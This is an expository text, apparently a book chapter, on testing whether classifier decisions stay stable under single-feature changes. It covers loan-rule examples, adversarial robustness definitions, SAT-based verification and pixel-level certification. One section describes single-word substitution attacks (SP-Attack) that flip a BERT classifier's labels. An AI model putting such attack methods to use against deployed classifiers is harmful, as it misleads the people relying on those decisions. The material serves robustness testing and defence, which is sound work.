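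Constraints can also make a classifier pass a stability test trivially. Suppose a form has two boxes, "employed" and "has a wage", and the lender's software requires them to match. The only possible instances are 00 and 11, which differ in two places. Neither has an adjacent instance, so both count as stable even if the lender accepts 11 and rejects 00. On a complete table, only a constant classifier can be stable at every instance, but if exclusions split the table into groups that single flips don't connect, a classifier can decide differently in each group and still be stable at every instance. A report on a stability test should therefore give the number of adjacent instances tested, and a tester who finds none should look for features that ought to change together.

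Some combinations of features are possible but very unlikely. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* that earlier methods often find reversals far from the training data, where they are hard to interpret. Their search stays close to the dataset, which gives more realistic examples of a model's weaknesses. But even if it finds nothing, an applicant with an unusual combination of features may still have an unstable decision. Excluding rare cases is therefore reasonable when looking for typical faults, but not when the test is meant to protect every applicant.

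### Testing only some of the features

A tester can also limit which features may change. The stability operator S then includes only the conditions for the chosen features. A decision that is stable under every single-feature flip is stable for any choice of features, but a decision that is stable for the chosen features can be unstable for the rest.

Flipping only protected features tests for bias. If sex is the only protected feature of the loan classifier, six of the eight decisions pass. The two that fail are Alice's rejection and the acceptance of 110, her male counterpart. Liu and Lorini treat both sex and address as protected, and their definition of bias, like Darwiche's, also covers changes to several protected features at once. Single flips can miss such a bias. If a lender accepted only men who live in the city centre, it would reject a woman from the suburbs. Changing only her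 sex or only her address would not reverse the decision, but changing both would. With several protected features, the tester therefore has to try all their combinations.

A security test flips only the features that an applicant can manipulate. Suppose the lender checks employment and sex against documents but takes the applicant's word about property. Ownership is critical for 100 and 101, but only Alice, at 100, would gain from lying about it. A security test can therefore ignore changes that turn an acceptance into a rejection, but a bias test shouldn't ignore them.

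Ahmad and colleagues use a single definition for both purposes because the mathematics requires only a list of features that may change. Their slides, *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, show two loan applicants of the same age and sex who differ only in spending (55,000 and 50,000) but get opposite decisions, both with high confidence. Whether this is a security problem depends on how easily an applicant can adjust or misreport spending. When an attacker can alter several features, the test also needs a limit on how many. *AdvCat* (2022), a method for assessing security classifiers with categorical inputs, lets testers adjust this limit to model weaker or stronger attackers.

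### More than two classes

When a classifier has three or more classes, the tester can look for any change of decision or only for a change to a particular class. Devos, Cascioli and Davis define robustness in both ways in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (2024). In the outing example, a friend who likes reading goes to the beach on a hot day. Changing the temperature changes the decision to the cinema, so the decision is unstable if any change counts. But no single change leads to the mountain, so the decision is stable with respect to that target. If the lender can also refer applications to a human, someone worried about fraud may care only about changes to "accept", whereas someone checking for data-entry errors would want to know about any change.

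Some verification programs handle several classes by comparing the target with one other class at a time. Devos and colleagues show that this can give wrong answers, using a small forest that adds up votes for classes 0, 1 and 2. For a person aged 32 with a height of 175 and a body mass index of 20, the totals are 15, 6 and 18, so the forest predicts class 2. Changing only the height to 201 gives 16, 20 and 8, so the forest predicts class 1. Class 0 beats class 1 in the first case and class 2 in the second, but no input makes it beat both at once. On benchmark datasets, they found that the usual method of checking robustness gave incorrect results between 7% and 30% of the time. The problem doesn't arise if the tester runs the complete classifier on each adjacent instance and checks the predicted class.

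A stability test needs a rule for tied votes. In Ji and Darwiche's account of random forests, any class with the most votes may be the decision. With five trees and votes of 2, 2 and 1, an instance belongs to both of the first two classes. Suppose that changing one feature makes the votes 3, 1 and 1. The first class is now the only winner, but it was already among the winners before the change. Ji and Darwiche merge the tied classes into one before they compute the radius, so they would not count this as a change. A bank's software, however, has to give the applicant one answer. If it resolves the original tie in favour of the second class, the applicant sees a different decision after the feature changes. A test of the deployed system should therefore use the same tie-breaking rule as the software.

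## How single-feature stability relates to adversarial perturbations

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an input, usually a small one, that an attacker chooses in order to make a classifier go wrong. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, reproduce a classic example in which an image classifier recognises a panda but answers "gibbon" after someone adds noise too faint for people to notice. Researchers who study such attacks have their own definition of robustness, and stability under single-feature changes is a special case of it. Mangal and colleagues call a classifier F *ε-locally robust* at x if

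F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The expression ‖x′ − x‖ₚ is the distance between the two inputs, and the inputs within distance ε form a *ball* around x. The number p determines how changes to several features combine into one distance.

### Four ways to measure a change

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines the usual distance measures. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to the features. L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any one feature. L0 is the number of features that differ, which is the Hamming distance. A decision is therefore stable exactly when the classifier is locally robust in an L0 ball of radius 1.

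On yes/no features coded as 0 and 1, every changed feature changes by exactly 1. If two instances differ in d features, their L1 distance is d, their L2 distance is √d, and their L∞ distance is 1 however large d is. For the loan classifier, the distances from 000 are:

| Instance | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 111 | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

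A tester can thus use a program written for L1 or L2 to test single flips, as long as the radius allows one flip but not two. For L2, the radius must be at least 1 and less than √2 (about 1.41); a radius of 2 allows up to four flips. The program must also restrict the inputs to 0 and 1, or it may report a change in the decision at an impossible input, such as a value of 0.4 for whether an applicant is employed.

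L∞ distance can't test single-feature stability when features are binary. If the radius is below 1, the ball contains only the instance itself and every decision passes, but at radius 1 it contains every possible input, so no decision passes unless the classifier is constant.

### One large change or many small ones

With numeric features, the L0 and L∞ tests can both be informative, but neither result implies the other. For example, a classifier might read 100 features between 0 and 1, multiply each by 0.1, and accept if the total is at least 9. An instance with every feature at 1 scores 10, a margin of 1. Moving any single feature to 0 lowers the score by only 0.1, so the acceptance is stable, and an attacker would have to set eleven features to 0 to reverse it. But lowering every feature by 0.15 reduces the score to 8.5, and the classifier rejects.

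Suppose a classifier uses one feature, with a weight of 1, and accepts if the feature's value is at least 0.5. When the value is 1, the margin is 0.5. Lowering the value by 0.4 leaves it at 0.6 and doesn't change the decision, but flipping it to 0 does.

For any weighted sum of features between 0 and 1, changing one feature can move the score by at most the largest absolute weight. Shifting every feature by up to ε can move it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The first classifier has a largest weight of 0.1 and a sum of 10, while both values are 1 for the second. A guarantee that faint noise won't change an image's class therefore does not guarantee that completely replacing one pixel won't change it.

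*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro et al., 2022) describes both kinds of attacker with one scheme. Each feature has a range within which the attacker can move it and a cost for moving it, and the attacker has a total budget. An L0 attacker can move a feature by any amount at a cost of 1, and its budget equals the number of features it may change. An L∞ attacker can move each feature by at most δ and has enough budget to move them all. The scheme also allows a weaker attacker that can move only one feature, by at most δ. A decision that withstands either of the first two attackers (with the same δ, and an L0 budget of at least 1) also withstands this one, so "robust to an attacker with a budget of one feature" can mean much less than stability.

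### A changed decision and a wrong decision

A stability test compares a classifier's decisions with each other, not with the correct classes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this point about robustness certificates, which are proofs that no input within a certain distance gets a different class. Such a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, but the original class may be wrong. In their example, a classifier that gives every input the same class is certified at every input but has low accuracy.

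A stability certificate doesn't show whether an attack has already happened. Suppose a lender accepts anyone who ticks at least three of twenty boxes, and an applicant who should have ticked none falsely ticks five. Reversing the acceptance would take three flips, so the decision is stable under any single flip, and a stability test on the submitted form would not reveal the false answers.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort out what researchers have meant by a successful perturbation. Write h for the classifier and c for the true class, and suppose an attacker turns x into x′. The three definitions compare h(x′) with different things:

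| Definition | The attack succeeds if | True classes the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | none |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | that of x |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | that of every x′ in the ball |

Stability and the robustness radius use the first definition, and so does the neural-network verification work in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). Another common measure is *certified robust accuracy*, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) defines as the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate. No corrupted-instance attack can succeed if the decision is correct and stays the same throughout the ball, so this measure belongs with the second definition. The terms are easy to confuse because Calzavara and colleagues call a decision "stable" if no permitted attack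 changes it and "robust" if it is also correct.

The three definitions can differ on the same example. Suppose that the lender's applicants repay their loans exactly when they are employed. The lender's rule, employed AND (male OR owner), is then wrong about one instance, Alice's. The next table gives the smallest number of flips needed for a successful attack under each definition.

| Instance | Decision | Would repay | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
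|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | reject | no | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 | reject | no | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 (Alice) | reject | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | accept | yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The decision at 111 is unstable because the applicant loses the loan if he loses his job. But he wouldn't repay without the job, so the new decision is correct, and it takes two flips to reach a mistake. The rejection of 000 is stable, but it takes only one flip to reach a mistake: if the applicant gets a job, the lender should accept him but still rejects him.

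If flipping a feature changes the true class, a classifier that gives both instances the same decision must be wrong about at least one of them. A tester therefore has to determine which flips should change the decision before counting an unstable decision as a fault or a stable one as a success.

Diochnos and colleagues point out that the definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original input and no permitted perturbation changes the true class. Both assumptions are reasonable for faint noise on a picture that the classifier recognises, since the noise doesn't change what the picture shows. The second often fails for yes/no features, because even the smallest possible change, such as the loss of a job or a positive blood test, may change the true class.

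Their main example uses *monotone conjunctions*, rules that accept an instance if every feature on some list is 1. Suppose a classifier h requires |h| features and all instances are equally likely. On average, half of those features are 0, and each of these must be flipped before h accepts. If none is 0, h already accepts, and one flip makes it reject. The average number of flips needed to change the prediction is |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|), which depends only on the classifier. The average number needed to reach an instance that h misclassifies also depends on the true rule c, which requires |c| features. This average lies between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1 if h and c differ, and is infinite if they are the same.

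The gap can be large in practice. Diochnos and colleagues ran a standard learning algorithm on instances with 100 features. The algorithm starts by requiring all 100 and drops a feature whenever it sees an instance that should be accepted without it. If the true rule requires 20 features, only about one random instance in a million satisfies it, so the training data almost never contain one. The algorithm then drops nothing, and the resulting classifier rejects practically everything. Changing its prediction takes about 50 flips on average, so the classifier looks extremely robust. But about 10 flips are enough to give an instance all 20 required features, and the classifier then wrongly rejects it.

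They favour the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees that a successful attack produces a mistake. Under it, no attack can succeed if h equals c, whereas the other two definitions may give a perfect classifier a poor score. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case. A *parity function* depends on whether the number of 1s among certain features is odd or even, so flipping any one of those features changes the true class. Under the corrupted-instance definition, a one-flip attack on the true function succeeds at every instance. A constant classifier gets a better score because it is vulnerable only at the half of instances it misclassifies.

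The error-region definition requires the tester to know the true class of instances that may never have occurred. A lender knows whether past borrowers repaid, but not whether each of them would have repaid without a job. The prediction-change definition does not require this knowledge, which is a good reason to use it for a test, as long as nobody reads the result as a measure of correctness.

### Learning to be right after one flip

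Gourdeau and colleagues prove that even a large training set doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will be right about the adjacent instances too, unless one makes assumptions about where the data come from. Their theorem uses the error-region definition, which they call "exact-in-the-ball", and an attacker who can flip a single bit. It concerns *concept classes*, which are sets of functions that might be the true one. A class is trivial if, for each number of features, it contains at most two functions and these disagree on every instance, like "accept everyone" and "reject everyone". An algorithm can learn a class efficiently and robustly under every distribution of instances only if the class is trivial. "Efficiently" here means that the number of training examples is at most polynomial in the number of features and the other learning parameters, while computing time is unlimited.

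Two features are enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose every past applicant with a job owned a home, and nobody else did. The rules "accept if employed" and "accept if owner" then fit the records equally well, and whichever one the algorithm picks, it will make no mistakes on new applicants from the same population. But if an attacker flips one of the two features, the applicant becomes an employed renter or a homeowner without a job. The two rules disagree about both, so any decision is wrong under one of them. The attacker can do this to every applicant, so the classifier's risks under the two rules add up to at least 1, and under one of them an attack succeeds at least half the time.

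For a general non-trivial class, Gourdeau and colleagues construct a distribution that gives every instance some probability but makes the informative ones so rare that a polynomial-size sample will probably miss them. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a classifier will be *correct* one flip away from the data. Stable classifiers are still possible, since a constant classifier is stable everywhere and needs no data.

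Assumptions about the distribution can restore the guarantee. Gourdeau and colleagues consider distributions in which a single flip changes an instance's probability by at most a fixed factor, which excludes the population of employed homeowners above. Under this assumption, parity functions are exactly learnable. Rules that test one feature after another in an if-then-else chain are robustly learnable against an attacker whose number of flips grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of features. A tester needs to know whether the training data included people on both sides of the flip, because otherwise the classifier's decision on the unseen side is a guess, even if it matches the decision on the other side.

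### Changing one word

Text classifiers provide some of the clearest evidence that an attack can succeed by changing one feature. Each position in a sentence is a feature whose value is a word from the classifier's vocabulary. With a 30,000-word vocabulary, a 43-word news item has about 1.3 million adjacent instances, each differing from it in one word.

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, began with the surprising observation that many successful attacks by existing methods changed only one word, though these methods may change several. On movie reviews, 66% of the successful attacks by a method called CLARE changed a single word. The same words also recurred across attacks. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made a classifier label business news as technology.

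They therefore defined two measures, using only sentences that the classifier gets right. The *flip capability* κ of a word is the share of these sentences that the classifier gets wrong when the word replaces at least one of the words in them, tried one at a time. The robustness ρ is the share of all sentence-word pairs in which no such replacement causes an error, so it equals 1 minus the average κ. Calculating both exactly for one classifier based on the language model BERT took 197 GPU hours on a set of news items and 115 on a set of movie reviews.

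The values of ρ were 90.9% for news and 83.8% for reviews. Even at 90.9%, an average of about 2,700 words per sentence can change the class, and a sentence is stable only if no word in the vocabulary can. Xu and colleagues' attack, SP-Attack, tries the 50 words with the highest κ at different positions and selects a result that reads fluently and stays close to the original in meaning. It succeeded on 82.7% of the news items and 93.5% of the reviews that the classifier had originally got right. The attack tried only a small fraction of the possible changes, so at least these shares of the decisions were unstable.

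These were errors only if the new sentence still deserved its old label. SP-Attack counts any prediction that differs from the original label as a success, which is the corrupted-instance definition. Changing the prediction by replacing "good" with "bad" in a review would count, even though the classifier should change its answer. Xu and colleagues had people check the altered texts, and these reviewers judged that 87% of the news items and 93% of the reviews kept their original label. So most of the successes were real mistakes, but a minority may have been correct responses to a changed meaning.

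Xu and colleagues added single-word changes to the training data and retrained the classifiers, which helped some more than others. SP-Attack's success rate on the BERT classifier fell to 33.7% for news and 61.8% for reviews, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but its rate on reviews for distilBERT, a smaller model, stayed at about 73%. The retrained BERT classifier for reviews had a ρ of 99.8% on a sample of its training sentences and 83.1% on test sentences. Anyone who reports ρ should therefore say which sentences it covers and include the share of stable sentences beside it.

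### From test points to their surroundings

A classifier that is stable on every test instance may still be unstable on other instances it classifies in use. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision tree and two sets of ten test points, where the points in the second set lie close to those in the first. The tree classifies nine of the ten points correctly in each set. But seven points in the first set are robust (correct and stable) and only four in the second, because more points in the second set happen to lie near a decision boundary.

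To fix this, they propose a stricter property, *resilience*. A classifier is resilient at x if its decision at x is correct and stable, and its decisions are also stable at every point in a chosen neighbourhood of x. The neighbourhood represents the points that might have been in the test set instead of x. In the illustration, both test sets have a resilience of 0.4.

The neighbourhood contains infinitely many points when features are numeric, so checking them one at a time is impossible. Calzavara and colleagues instead use a *data-independent stability analysis*, which works out from the classifier alone where it is stable. Their tree reads two numbers. If x₁ is at most 10, it answers +1 when x₂ is at most 5. If x₁ is above 10, it answers +1 when x₂ is at most 8. Otherwise it answers −1. For an attacker who can move one feature by up to 1, the analysis finds three unstable areas:

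- x₁ at most 10, and x₂ above 4 and up to 6
- x₁ above 10, and x₂ above 7 and up to 9
- x₁ above 9 and up to 11, and x₂ above 5 and up to 8

In the third area, moving x₁ across 10 switches the tree to its other threshold for x₂. The tree is stable everywhere else, including at (8, 6.3). But (8, 5.9) is unstable, so the tree isn't resilient at (8, 6.3) if the neighbourhood extends 0.5 in each direction.

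With yes/no features, the smallest useful neighbourhood of an instance is the instance itself and those that differ from it in one feature. Requiring stability at all of them means applying the operator S twice, so a correct decision is resilient in this sense exactly when its robustness radius is at least 3. The lender's rejection of 000 is not resilient, because Alice is one flip away and her decision is unstable.

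Robustness can be much higher than resilience. On one dataset with 48 features, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Calzavara and colleagues trained a single decision tree that classified every test point correctly. Against an attacker who could move one feature by up to 0.2, 93.3% of the points were robust, but the guaranteed resilience was only 39.9%, even with neighbourhoods that extended just 0.03 in each direction. The guaranteed figure was low not just because the analysis was cautious, since only 40.1% of the points were robust in all of the 100 alternative test sets they sampled from the neighbourhoods. In other cases the two measures agreed, and a tree for a diabetes dataset scored 62.3% on both.

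The analysis is exact enough to be useful on small models, but it becomes slow on larger ones. It took seconds for a set of 9 trees and about 16 minutes for a set of 17. Preliminary experiments on handwritten digits, with 784 features, suggested that it might not scale to that many features.

### Is local robustness worth testing?

Izza and Marques-Silva argue that the usual way of assessing robustness is misguided. Hornischer's argument about small steps implies that no classifier can be robust at every input unless it is constant, so testers who check only a sample of inputs may miss the places where it fails. Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate this with a classifier that reads one number and switches class at about 0.6946. The nearest training example is 0.7, so the classifier passes a robustness test on the training data for any change smaller than about 0.0054, even though an arbitrarily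 small change can switch the class of an input at the threshold.

They also searched 13 *binarized* neural networks for pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and get different classes. The internal values of these networks are restricted so that logical solvers can handle them. They gave a solver two copies of each network, and it found a pair every time, taking 0.24 to 158 seconds. Theory already guaranteed that such pairs existed, and the inputs could be any combination of pixel values, so they need not look like real images.

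Izza and Marques-Silva criticize the practice, common in competitions between verification programs, of checking a sample of inputs and then calling the network robust. They conclude that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so". This is a valid objection to generalising from a sample to the whole model, but it does not invalidate results about individual inputs. For example, the lender's rejection of 000 is stable even though Alice's rejection is not.

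Mangal and colleagues defend local robustness as a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. They expect it only at inputs from the distribution the model will be used on, not at every possible input. Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate this argument and answer that someone has to estimate that distribution from a tiny part of the input space, and that an unlikely input is still possible. The strength of this answer depends on the application. Most combinations of pixel values are static that no camera will produce, but every row of the loan table could describe a real person.

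A certificate for a single input is also reliable only if the program that issues it is correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness and reports faults in both the design and the implementation of earlier certifiers.

Another reply is to let the classifier abstain. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that check each input as it arrives and withhold the answer if the check fails. Calzavara and colleagues show how to turn any classifier into such a system, by keeping its decision wherever the analysis has proved it stable and abstaining everywhere else. Two inputs that an attacker could exchange for each other then never get conflicting answers, although one or both may get none. The impossibility argument no longer applies, because the classifier doesn't have to switch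 directly from one class to the other. However, the classifier may abstain on many inputs when features are few and each one matters. In the loan example with single flips, the lender would automatically reject 000 and refer the other seven kinds of applicant to a human.

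## Testing one decision by evaluation or a SAT query

The fastest way to test a decision is to run the classifier on the instance and on each adjacent instance. With n yes/no features, this takes n + 1 evaluations. The result is exact and shows whether the instance is stable and which features are critical. For the applicant at 000, the test needs only the four decisions that the auditor knew in the earlier example.

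An outside auditor can run this test without knowing how the classifier works, even on software whose internals are secret, as long as the auditor can submit made-up applications. Without knowledge of the internals, the auditor needs all n + 1 evaluations to confirm that a decision is stable, because any adjacent instance left out might get a different decision. Two evaluations can be enough to show that a decision is unstable.

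Features with more than two values only make the list longer. For a set of decision trees with numeric features, testing one value from each interval between thresholds is enough, and a computer can test several thousand of these values quickly.

### The cost of going further

Evaluation can also find the robustness radius. The tester checks every instance at distance 1, then every instance at distance 2, and so on until the decision changes. The number of instances grows quickly with distance. The table shows how many there are at each distance for 256 yes/no features, as in the 16 by 16 digit images, and how long checking them takes at an assumed 10,000 evaluations per second.

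| Distance | Instances at that distance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 | 32,640 | 3 seconds |
| 3 | 2,763,520 | 4.6 minutes |
| 4 | 174,792,640 | 4.9 hours |
| 5 | 8,809,549,056 | 10 days |

A stability test checks only single-feature flips, so it stops after the first row. Ruling out changes to four or five features requires either a classifier whose structure makes the check easier or a program that can analyze many instances at once.

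### A shortcut for linear classifiers

A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are 1, and accepts if the score reaches a threshold. With yes/no features, logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers have this form. Flipping a feature moves the score by the same amount whatever the other features are, so the most damaging set of k flips is the k that individually move the score furthest towards the threshold. To find the radius, the tester makes the flips in order, starting with the one that moves the score furthest in that direction, and counts how many it takes to change the decision.

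Shi and colleagues give an example of a single neuron that accepts when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

At A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 the score is 2.10, which is 1.58 above the threshold. Flipping A lowers the score by 1.15, flipping C by 1.05, and flipping B by 0.95. All three losses are smaller than 1.58, so the decision is stable. Flipping both A and C lowers the score by 2.20, to −0.10, and the neuron rejects, so the radius is 2.

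The lender's rule is linear too. It accepts when 2 × employed + male + owner ≥ 3, which gives the same eight decisions as before. Alice scores 2, and flipping either her sex or her home ownership raises her score to 3, so she is accepted. An employed man who owns his home scores 4. If he sells it, he scores 3 and is still accepted. So a rejected instance changes when its score reaches the threshold, but an accepted one changes only when its score falls below it. A program that treats the two cases alike will get some radii wrong by one or more.

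### Why the radius is hard to compute in general

In most other classifiers, the effect of one flip depends on the other features, so sorting doesn't work. Shi and colleagues prove that deciding whether r(x) > k is *coNP-complete* when the classifier, the instance and k are all part of the input. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, which here is an instance within distance k that gets a different decision. The complete problems are the hardest in coNP, and a fast method for any of them would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

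The proof of hardness starts from the coNP-complete problem of deciding whether a formula g is true for all values of its n features, where g is made of several conditions joined by OR, such as (A AND B) OR (NOT A). Let L be a new feature, let the classifier be f = g OR L, and let x be any instance in which L is 1. Then f accepts x.

- If g is always true, f accepts everything, and the radius of x is infinite.
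- If g is false for some values of its features, f rejects the instance that combines those values with L = 0. That instance differs from x in at most n + 1 features, so the radius is at most n + 1.

So g is always true exactly when r(x) > n + 1, and a fast way to decide whether r(x) > n + 1 would also decide whether g is always true. The published proof uses r(x) ≥ n + 1, which is off by one. For example, if g is the single feature A, then n = 1 and f = A OR L. The instance 11 then has radius 2, which equals n + 1, although A isn't always true. The theorem holds with the strict inequality.

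A stability test is still easy, because it sets k to 1 and needs only n + 1 evaluations. The hardness proof sets k to n + 1 so that the search has to cover the whole table. For any other fixed k, the number of instances within reach grows no faster than about nᵏ, which is polynomial in n. The table above shows that this number can still be very large when k is 5.

The difficulty also depends on the type of classifier. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show that deciding whether changing at most k features can alter a decision takes polynomial time for linear classifiers and for decision diagrams that never test a feature twice on one path, but is NP-complete for neural networks with several layers. The radius is easy to compute for a decision tree, where it is the smallest number of tests the instance would fail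 on any path to a leaf with the other decision. Shi and colleagues note that it can also be computed for an ordered decision diagram (OBDD) in time proportional to the diagram's size. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* proves that finding a nearest instance with the other decision becomes NP-hard when trees are combined into random forests or boosted trees, as it is for binarized networks.

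In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) review the known results and prove that in several settings it is hard even to approximate the smallest change within a fixed factor. They also point out that the popular programs for finding such changes mostly use heuristics and don't guarantee the smallest one. If one of these programs finds that changing three features flips an applicant's decision, the radius is at most 3 and may well be 1.

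### Writing the test as a SAT query

A *SAT solver* is a program that takes a logical formula with yes/no variables and either finds values that make the formula true or establishes that there are none. Such solvers can often handle formulas with far too many combinations to try one by one. To use one on a decision, the tester describes an unknown instance x′ with three groups of conditions:

- x′ differs from x in at most k features;
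- the variables for the classifier's internal steps and its output have the values that x′ produces;
- the output differs from the decision on x.

For the applicant at 000 and k = 1, the features that differ between 000 and x′ are those equal to 1 in x′, since every feature of 000 is 0.

1. At most one of employed, male and owner is 1.
2. helper = male OR owner
3. accept = employed AND helper
4. accept = 1

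Conditions 3 and 4 force employed and helper to be 1. Condition 1 then forces male and owner to be 0, so condition 2 forces helper to be 0, which is a contradiction. The formula is *unsatisfiable*, so the rejection is stable. With k = 2, the solver can set employed and male to 1 and owner to 0. This is the instance 110, so the radius is 2.

Most solvers require the formula as a list of *clauses*, each of which joins variables or their negations by OR. "At most one" becomes a clause for every pair of features, such as "not employed or not male", which makes 32,640 clauses for 256 features. For k = 3, listing every forbidden combination would take about 175 million clauses, so encoders instead add variables that keep a running count of the changes.

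Shi and colleagues suggest finding the radius by repeating the query for different values of k. The radius is the smallest k for which the formula has a solution. Halving the range of k each time takes about eight or nine queries for 256 features. A *MaxSAT* solver can find the radius in one query. It satisfies every compulsory condition and as many optional conditions as possible. The tester makes the classifier and the different decision compulsory, and adds one optional condition per feature for keeping its value. For 000, the best solution keeps one of the three features and changes two.

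A solution to the SAT query is a concrete instance, so anyone can check that it changes the decision by running the deployed classifier on it. An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that no instance within distance k changes the decision, but only if the formula describes the classifier correctly and the solver has made no mistake.

Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024), in *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, use the same kind of argument to check properties of medical and other models. They turn the Bayesian network into a decision diagram, then write the diagram as clauses and add the opposite of the property. If the formula has no solution, the property holds. Otherwise, the solver can list all the solutions as counterexamples. In a stability test with yes/no features and k = 1, each solution corresponds to one critical feature, so the number of solutions is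 the sensitivity.

One of their queries can also reduce the number of evaluations the evaluation test needs. It checks whether the decision changes at most once as a feature rises from its lowest value to its highest, as one would expect of a credit score. The formula contains three copies of the model with increasing values of the feature, and the solver searches for a low-high-low or high-low-high pattern in the outputs. If it proves that no such pattern exists, a tester need only evaluate the lowest and highest bands of a ten-band income feature. If both give the original decision, all the bands between them do too.

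### Trees and binarized networks

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that a solver needs between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds to verify sets of trees against perturbations of a fixed size, depending mainly on the dataset. Random forests took roughly ten times as long as boosted trees, and the time grew exponentially with the size of the model. A test of single-feature changes can avoid the solver by evaluating the trees once per interval, which leaves the solver for changes to several features together.

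Binarized networks suit SAT solvers because every neuron's output is a yes/no variable. Each neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least a certain number of its inputs have the value that pushes its output towards 1. Writing this condition as clauses can produce millions of them for a network with a few hundred neurons. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, therefore built a solver that handles the neurons directly. It counts how many of a neuron's inputs are fixed for and against an output of 1, and fixes the output once the remaining inputs can't change it.

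They started with 960 robustness queries, each a search for an instance within Hamming distance ε that gets a different output, and selected the 125 with no solution. These are more demanding because the solver has to rule out every instance within that distance. With a limit of 500 seconds per query, the new solver answered all 125, in 16 seconds on average. It also wrote a proof for each answer, and a separate, formally verified checker confirmed 124 of the proofs within the limit. A leading general-purpose SAT solver working from clauses answered 77. Another kind of solver answered 123, but its checker confirmed only 67 of the proofs in time.

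The meaning of such results depends on which changes the program allows. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) describes robustness queries on networks built from logic gates, in which ε = 1 permits one bit to flip in *each* numeric feature. An applicant's age, income and working hours could all change at once, so passing the query is a stronger result than stability under changes to the next interval. But it doesn't cover categorical features, since the queries hold them fixed.

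### Changing a few pixels

Evaluation can still determine whether changing one pixel of a small greyscale image changes the decision. An image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has 199,920 adjacent instances. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 17 billion, because each pixel can take any of nearly 16.8 million colours. Verification programs avoid listing them by treating pixel values as continuous and proving that no value in the range changes the decision.

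Many of these programs replace each neuron by simple linear functions that lie above and below it, then calculate a lower bound on the winning class's lead over each rival. If all these bounds are positive, the decision is safe. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) show how to calculate the bounds when at most t pixels may change. As with a linear classifier, they find the most that each pixel could lower the linear function and add up the t largest reductions. In an example with three inputs, of which two may change, they want to prove that the network's output can't be negative. Letting all three inputs change gives a lower bound of −1, which isn't enough, but counting only the two largest reductions gives 0.05.

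In real networks the linear functions fit loosely, and the errors build up from layer to layer. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen took the first 100 test images for each of eight networks and allowed one pixel to change. The table compares how many images an exact verifier found robust with how many the bounds alone could prove robust.

| Images | Network | Correctly classified | Robust to one pixel | Proved by bounds alone |
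|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6×200 PGD | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| Digits | ConvSmall | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| Digits | ConvSmallPGD | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| Digits | ConvMedPGD | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| Digits | ConvBig | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Clothing | ConvSmallPGD | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Clothing | ConvMedPGD | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| Colour photographs | ConvSmallPGD | 70 | 61 | 0 |

A decision can be stable even if it has not been proved stable. For the last four networks, no decision on these images was proved stable, but about 93% of the correct decisions were stable.

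Exact verifiers combine such bounds with a systematic division into cases. One verifier, CoVerD, chooses sets of pixels so that every group of t pixels lies inside at least one set, then tries to prove each set safe. It splits any set it cannot prove safe into smaller ones. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's bounds made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest robust images, but some still took hours on eight graphics processors, with a five-hour limit per image.

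*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, November 2026) presents a faster exact verifier. The verifier can start by assuming that a few pixels have changed and leaving the others open, so one successful proof covers a very large number of combinations. If the bounds fail, it fixes one more changed pixel and tries again. If the bounds still fail once all the changed pixels are fixed, it passes the case to an exact optimisation program.

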